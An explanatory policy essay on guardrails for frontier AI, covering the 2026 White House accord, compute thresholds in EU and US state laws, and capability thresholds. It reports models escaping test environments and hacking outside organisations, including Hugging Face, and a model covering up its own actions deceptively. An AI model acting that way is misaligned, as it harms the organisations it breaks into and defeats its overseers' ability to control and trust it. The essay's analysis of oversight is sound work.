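# What counts as a meaningful guardrail on frontier AI

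## What is a guardrail on frontier AI, and what makes one meaningful?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems companies build on them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry without separate training for each job. Few companies can afford to make such models. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Nvidia designs much of the hardware they use. Their nearest rivals are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Governments and developers often say that these models need guardrails, but they seldom say what would count as one.

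A model goes through several stages on its way to the public, and a rule can apply at any of them. The first is training, in which the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjusts them until the network predicts the data well and performs well on tasks. Developers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 of them. Next, the company's own staff usually start using the model to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins before outsiders know that the model exists.

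Developers release models in one of two ways. Most American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if necessary. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Once published, the weights can't be recalled. After either kind of release, other companies connect the model to email, databases and payment systems. There it increasingly works as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself.

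When a rule takes effect matters a good deal, because one that applied only on release would do nothing about a break-in by a model still in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

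### Three meanings of one word

Engineers use "guardrail" to mean software that screens users' requests or a model's outputs and blocks, for example, instructions for making a nerve agent. Lawyers and politicians more often mean a rule that restrains how companies develop or use frontier AI, such as a statute, a regulation or a company's public commitment. Diplomats use the word for arrangements that keep rivalry between states from turning into a crisis.

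A filter restrains a model, whereas a rule restrains the company, which can quickly switch off a filter it wrote. The two are easy to confuse because a company may well install a filter to comply with a rule.

The diplomatic sense has one clear example in AI so far. The United States and China have agreed on a single sentence saying that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The journalist David Sanger (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get Beijing to accept it. An arrangement between states does not have to be an agreement. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that, under this approach, neither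 country would make its own testing or restraint conditional on the other doing the same.

The political quarrels of 2026 concern rules and arrangements between states, and "guardrail" below means one or the other, never the filter.

### The parts of a rule, and six tests

The drafters of a law meant to keep AI from helping anyone make a pathogen would have six things to settle. Real drafters often leave some of them unsettled.

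- What it covers: any company that trains AI models in the country.
- The trigger, meaning the observable condition that brings the duties into force: the company trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- The duty: the company must test the model for help with biological weapons before anyone uses it, staff included.
- How anyone checks: a government inspector may read the test records and repeat the tests.
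- What follows a breach: a fine, and a ban on using the model until the company has done the testing.
- How the rule changes: the regulator reconsiders the figure of 10^26 every year.

A red line is a special case in which the duty is simply never to do the thing, whatever the safeguards.

A rule can have all six parts and still accomplish nothing. To be meaningful, it should change what at least one company does. Its trigger should apply to dangerous models and not to harmless ones. Someone outside the company must be able to tell whether it complies. The rule has to cover every actor that matters, because a single developer outside it can do the damage alone and take customers from those that comply. It has to keep working as the technology changes. And those it binds have to find it acceptable, even if they dislike it. A company that finds a rule intolerable will lobby against it, relocate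 or cheat, and a state will refuse to sign.

American law already contains a shorter list of this kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates agreements with companies when a foreign investment might endanger national security. By law, each agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team at the committee negotiated such agreements, applies that standard to AI. The standard deals well with behaviour and observation. It doesn't address coverage or durability, probably because a CFIUS agreement concerns one transaction between known parties, and nobody expects the transaction to change fundamentally within six months, as they normally would with frontier AI.

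The six tests also conflict with each other. The imaginary law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easy to check, because an inspector can calculate the total from how many chips a company ran, how fast and for how long. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger. A developer with a better training method may produce a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation and not trigger the law, while a huge model that knows no biology triggers it needlessly. If the drafters replaced the number with "gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon", the rule would target the harm directly, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a given model had crossed the line.

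### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent American guardrail of 2026 is a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's new official term for AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day, and for now it has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the accord is not specifically about such AI.

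OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. The other five companies signed through their chief executives: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of each model during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. ("Alignment" usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
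2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes whatever they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

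The page has large gaps when compared with the six parts of a rule. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models but doesn't define "frontier". It has no trigger, such as a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation) or a capability threshold (a set thing the model can do), at which a company must do more or stop. It also sets no consequences for a breach. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that there are no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, and no system of government certification. The companies will revise the standards at their own meetings.

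The signatories have since added dates, following a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committees is softer, because each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

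#### How it does on the tests

The accord was initially weak as a way to change behaviour. Sanger observes that many of the executives at the signing were already taking the steps they agreed to. The CFIUS negotiator criticises the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, which gives nobody a way to show that a company has broken its word, and "will" appears only where the companies promise to hold meetings. This criticism is a little harsh, because the closing lines, as Republic World quotes them, describe each company as "committed to doing this". The December dates are a real improvement because people can check whether Meta has hired an outside auditor by New Year's Eve, though that won't show whether the auditor finds anything or Meta acts on it. The standards due in January are "internal", which apparently means that each company writes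 its own.

The best evidence that a company will restrain itself is that OpenAI ended work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of deception, covering up its own actions. OpenAI made that decision before the accord was signed, so the accord didn't cause it. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team helps only if management has to listen to it, and the accord lets management decide whether to listen.

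The accord's subjects track the harm. Its clause on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways describes what had gone wrong that summer at three of the signatories. But the accord doesn't specify how much signatories must do. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that the text neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. One company's controls could be ten times laxer than another's and both would satisfy the wording. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, noticed that the accord also contains nothing about the pace of development. Two weeks earlier, in mid-September, Amodei had argued for slowing the development of new models until safeguards caught up, and both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had voiced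 agreement.

The accord looks weakest to outsiders on observation, though this is also where it might improve most. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The text sets no standard for auditors' qualifications, their independence or what they must test, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Companies don't have to publish what the auditor finds, so the public may have to take their word that they passed. Nor can victims of a misbehaving model be relied on to raise the alarm, since some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into over the summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

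Accounts differ on how much outside scrutiny the companies promised. Sanger reported that they had committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. That would be a substantial promise, similar to the embedded evaluators (assessors with continuing, employee-like access) Amodei had called for. But in the wording Republic World quotes, the companies only "partner with" an external auditor or evaluator, which could mean one visit a year.

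The accord covers only part of the industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the White House that day but did not sign. Neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, or the executives of the defence software company Palantir. No Chinese developer is a party. The accord may still affect some companies that did not sign, because, as Arnold & Porter's lawyers observe, voluntary commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that never made them. If somebody sues over damage done by a model, a court may ask what a careful developer would have done, and it could look to what the six large developers agreed to.

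The accord does well on durability. A regulation that prescribed each technical safeguard could be obsolete within a year or so. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have controls that work, and to let an outsider test them, may age considerably better. Banks and public companies have long been subject to similar requirements. The accord also contains no numbers that could go out of date.

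The accord was also plainly acceptable. Six fierce competitors signed it, including Amodei, who called it only "a start". But it lasts well and offends nobody largely because it contains few commitments that anyone could catch a company breaking, which is also the cause of most of its failures.

#### Are voluntary rules worth having?

Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". This drew a lot of mockery, but the case for voluntary rules is better than the mockery suggests. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that having companies accept new controls and audits now is far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He is hard to fault on the timing, since a state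 visit by President Xi Jinping of China a few days earlier had produced only one concrete result on AI, a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking. Companies also know things about their models that regulators do not. And Congress could use the pledge as a draft for a statute, keeping its four layers and adding standards for auditors and penalties for ignoring them.

President Joe Biden had already obtained similar pledges from many of the same firms in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University (and has consulted for Anthropic), told Sanger that the administration knew they would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode the order. By September 2026 the layers of early warning that the companies had built since 2023 had, by their own accounting, failed; they discovered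 virtually all the incidents after the fact. Sanger adds that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs, nor is Boeing allowed to certify its own aircraft. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the developers remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The disagreement is about what happens when compliance is expensive. A voluntary rule can quickly get companies to do what they already half wanted to do. The hard case is when an auditor objects to a finished model that will earn billions, and a rival is about to release a similar one. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, but the accord sets no rule for what the committee must do next. When the companies signed, they had no supervisor and no deadline, but the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, had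 already given those banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

### Three pressures on any limit

This is only partly due to one thin document or one administration. Anyone drafting a limit on frontier AI in 2026 would face fast progress, wide deployment and the incentives of rivals, even with the best intentions and full legal powers.

AI is advancing fast enough to make a rule outdated before people agree on its wording. After the July break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and largely restarted, all well before any legislature could have acted. The Center for American Progress warns that frontier models may outstrip people's ability to understand and control them, if they have not done so already. Progress may also accelerate through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI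 systems help build more capable ones. OpenAI's chief scientist has written about the need for "Pacing RSI", where pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without halting it.

The more widely AI is deployed, the more places there are where something can go wrong. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant, and the US government opened America.gov, an AI-powered entrance to federal services. Each time a model is connected to someone's accounts or machinery, a person or business makes that decision, not the developer's safety team. A rule addressed to six companies affects those decisions only indirectly, and may not affect them at all once a developer has published a model's weights.

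Companies and governments also have financial and competitive reasons not to slow down. Many on Wall Street expect Anthropic's flotation to value it at more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in the same week that it shelved a model. Trump's objection to slowing down is that China would not: "Whoever wins AI wins." Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Coordination is essential because a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to those that do not, and governments reason about each other in much the same way.

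## Can computing power mark the line?

Lawmakers have come closer to agreeing on what triggers a rule than on any other part of it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all decide which models their frontier AI laws cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the three states set theirs at 10^26. A company whose model passes the threshold takes on duties that smaller developers don't have.

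Training computation has several advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Runs of this size cost many millions of dollars, so the law would not cover most universities and start-ups, even without a long list of exemptions. For years, more computation also fairly reliably produced a more capable model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier. GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent page-long story, whereas GPT-4 could pass a bar exam.

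For a standard language model the sum is short: C ≈ 6ND. C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly how many operations each parameter needs for each token: two to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of data therefore takes

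6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly ten times the EU's line and just short of the states' line, which another 2 trillion tokens would take the model past. For a real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU's line but below California's.

Neither number marks a known point of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that no research identifies 10^26 FLOP as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. The figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and most of the bill's supporters saw it as a rough way to identify the models that would follow GPT-4. The SB 1047 threshold is nearly five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, while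 the EU's is about half.

### Four laws and two numbers

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but its developer can contest this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model trained with less computing power if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Developers of models in this class must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of other general-purpose models, a category that starts at about 10^23 FLOP, mainly have to document their work and respect copyright.

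The Commission gained the power to enforce all this on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It made its first formal demands for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent some of them to developers of the most advanced models to find out about security and outside testing. The Act may apply even to models that a company keeps in-house, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

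California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intending to, is a "frontier developer". Such a developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models.

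New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies both of California's thresholds. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. An earlier, tougher version counted a developer as large once it had spent $100 million on computation for frontier models, whatever its revenue, according to JD Supra. Legislators replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

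Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same pattern, but it alone among the three state laws requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. The White House accord contains no such conditions.

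| Law | Line | Company test | Main duties | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | None | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The Commission |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | The legislature, with yearly official advice from January 2027 |
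| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Same | Framework; 72-hour reports; a disclosure statement every two years | The legislature, with possible advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Same | 72-hour reports; framework and annual audit from 2028 | The legislature, with possible advice from 2029 |

Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers could train the most powerful model in the world and still sit in the lighter tier. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer, wherever it is based.

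Of the four, only the EU has given an executive body, the Commission, the power to change its computing threshold. New York's supervisory office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the Act doesn't expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold. The Commission hasn't been quick to use its power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

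### How a fixed line decays

Suppose that each year developers need only 1/g as much computation to train a model to the same performance. After t years, a model trained with T FLOP matches one that would have needed T × g^t at the start. If g is 3, that is a factor of 27 after three years. A developer that stayed just under 10^26 FLOP in 2029 could train a model as good as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. To keep covering models of the same capability, legislators would have to lower the line from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's current line.

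The speed of the decay depends heavily on g:

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Gain over three years | Line that would catch what 10^26 catches now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Nobody knows g well. The usual central estimate is about 3, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method, looking for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. It found savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but it had few examples and describes the method as quite unreliable. Still, if 10 were right, after three years the line would have to fall to 10^23,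 the point at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate, g. Ho and colleagues' estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 3,360-fold for the same period, or about 2.3-fold a year, and most of that came from two changes. These were the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The gains also depended on scale, and for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP the improvement over the decade might have been only 20-fold. A law that divided its threshold by three every January would therefore look more scientific than it was. The threshold might stay roughly right for years, and then one new design could make it badly wrong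 within months.

Most of these figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic has informally estimated that better methods in the later stages add a further threefold gain each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Together, the two gains would make g about 9 and the three-year factor 729. The estimates also predate the acceleration in pretraining that OpenAI's own data show for 2026, so the true rate may now be higher.

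Lowering the threshold each year would suit a law meant to catch a fixed level of danger, but a law meant to cover only the handful of leading models would have to raise it. The computation behind the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the threshold would have to rise at about that rate. After three years it would stand at about 1.3 × 10^28, more than 3,000 times the 3.7 × 10^24 needed to catch a fixed level of danger. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, because once last year's frontier abilities become cheap, a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier.

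California has more or less chosen to move the line with the frontier. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition of "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, which will probably mean raising the computing threshold. In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left those models to a future law.

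If the line stays where it is, the number of models above it will grow quickly. In February 2025 no known model had crossed 10^26, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). By mid-2026 a handful had, and Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated the world's total stock of AI computation and divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. They think these forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the database they used leaves out some models.

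The EU would have the most models to supervise. Its unit for evaluating them had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At that size, the forecast for 2028 would mean three to eight models per staff member. The unit could grow, but an overloaded regulator is likely to spend much of its time on models that are merely large.

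### What the count leaves out

Even a perfectly adjusted threshold would measure only the computation that goes into a model before anyone uses it. A model also computes whenever it answers a question, and since September 2024 developers have known how to get better answers by having it compute more. That month OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it replies. OpenAI had trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize this example because many people had expected the next big advance to come from a far bigger training run, the kind that SB 1047 was meant to cover. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, though outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't published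 how much computation it used. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects.

The state laws deal with part of this. All three count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't train a modest model, improve it greatly later and report only the initial training. But counting those later operations doesn't help much if each one adds far more capability than a pretraining operation does. And none of the three laws counts the computation a model uses while it runs. A customer who gives a model a hundred times longer to think may make it considerably more dangerous without changing its parameters or legal status.

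Computing thresholds can also miss models made by distillation. If a company spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then trains a small one on its answers, the small model can acquire many of the large one's abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation. The states' definitions count the original training run and later modifications, but don't appear to add the large model's computation to the small one's total. The first version of the RAISE Act did cover distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. Unfortunately, the amended text omits that clause, which was one of the few attempts to address the problem in law.

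Developers increasingly have dozens or hundreds of small models work on a task together, and the group could be dangerous even if each model is below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that information. Neither model need be especially dangerous alone, and assessing them one at a time could easily miss the danger of connecting them.

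Finally, the count itself is less simple than 6ND suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a regulator would have to settle:

- Should the total include the computation that other models used to generate training data?
- When a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the wasted work count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does its total keep rising until it crosses the line?
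- If a model above the line helps to invent a much more efficient design, does the law cover the successor that uses it?

Each of these questions has several reasonable answers, and a developer close to the line will prefer whichever one keeps it below. Article 53 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods. Three state governments, by contrast, are interpreting the same sentence separately, so a model could fall on different sides of the line in Illinois and California.

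### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence, calls computation an imperfect proxy for risk and discusses Sara Hooker's objection that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. It argues that regulators need a cheap way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that computation is the best one available because regulators can quantify it early and outsiders can check it. But it says computation should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes using computation to select which models to examine, and tests of what those models can do to help decide which safety measures to apply.

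Using the threshold as a filter to select models for testing is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models. If a huge model turns out to know no biology, its developer has lost little more than the money spent on tests. The filter is a weaker answer to the complaint that dangerous models fall below the threshold, because those models are never selected for testing. For them, the differences between the laws matter more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold because of what it can do, but the states can't. Under SB 53, a developer would have no duty to report a serious incident caused by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The law only "encourages" frontier developers to report such incidents.

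Legislators could fix this without giving up computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that legislators provide a way to replace the measure itself, as well as to update the number. SB 53, enacted a few months later, provides only for yearly recommendations. The Department of Technology makes these, and it has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on all three criteria, so the department may find it hard to recommend anything else.

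### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather attach the trigger to companies than to models. Only five to ten American companies develop frontier AI, and they change much more slowly than their models do. So a law could apply to any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than a certain amount a year (for illustration, $1 billion) on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. It would then cover the company's activities as a whole.

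They compare this with the way American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one, since a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Banks are supervised continuously, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Frontier AI looks more like banking. Some of its worst risks come from how a company is run rather than from any one model. The company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous project. Regulating the company also avoids much of the argument about when an altered model counts as a new one, because the company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models.

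The state laws already partly do this. A model's compute triggers them, but several of their duties cover the whole company's conduct, such as guarding model weights and managing the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps most of the faults of the compute trigger.

A company could split its spending among subsidiaries so that none of them passed $1 billion. The paper treats this as a minor concern because courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one. There are also so few companies at the frontier that it would be easy to notice if one owner suddenly had several laboratories spending $900 million each.

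A more serious problem is that a spending line also becomes outdated. Hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If g is 3, each dollar buys about 3.9 times as much effective training every year, and about 59 times as much after three years. A company could spend $900 million every year and end up with models far more dangerous than those that first justified the law. This hardly matters if the aim is to watch the leading companies, since they will keep spending more than everyone else. But if the aim is to identify models that pose a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, spending is about as poor a guide as a FLOP count.

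Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the risks it would miss. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and probably wouldn't work without close cooperation between governments. They most confidently support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would be useful however much the attacker's model had cost to train.

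## Can dangerous capabilities mark the line?

A rule can also depend on what a model can do. If a model could help a beginner make a nerve agent, its developer would have to take precautions, whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. A capability threshold like this targets the danger directly and remains effective as training gets cheaper. It would also cover the small distilled models that fall below a compute threshold. But applying it requires finding out what the model can do, preferably before anyone misuses it.

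Most capability thresholds are part of an if-then rule: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Such rules are politically attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can accept the same one. Those who doubt the danger expect it to place almost no burden on them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe what a complete version would contain, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the share of harmful requests its safeguards stop. Once the danger score reaches a set level, the protection score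 has to reach a matching one. If it can't, the company pauses development or deployment until it can. The levels should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest recent example of a policy that draws lines by dangerous capability. It defines two levels, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes in full. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it too. The levels apply to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

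OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks that no longer need a skilled attacker. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

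In early August 2026, an unreleased model called Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. The company therefore slowed Astra's development until it had the safeguards its framework required, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, which is that a different OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

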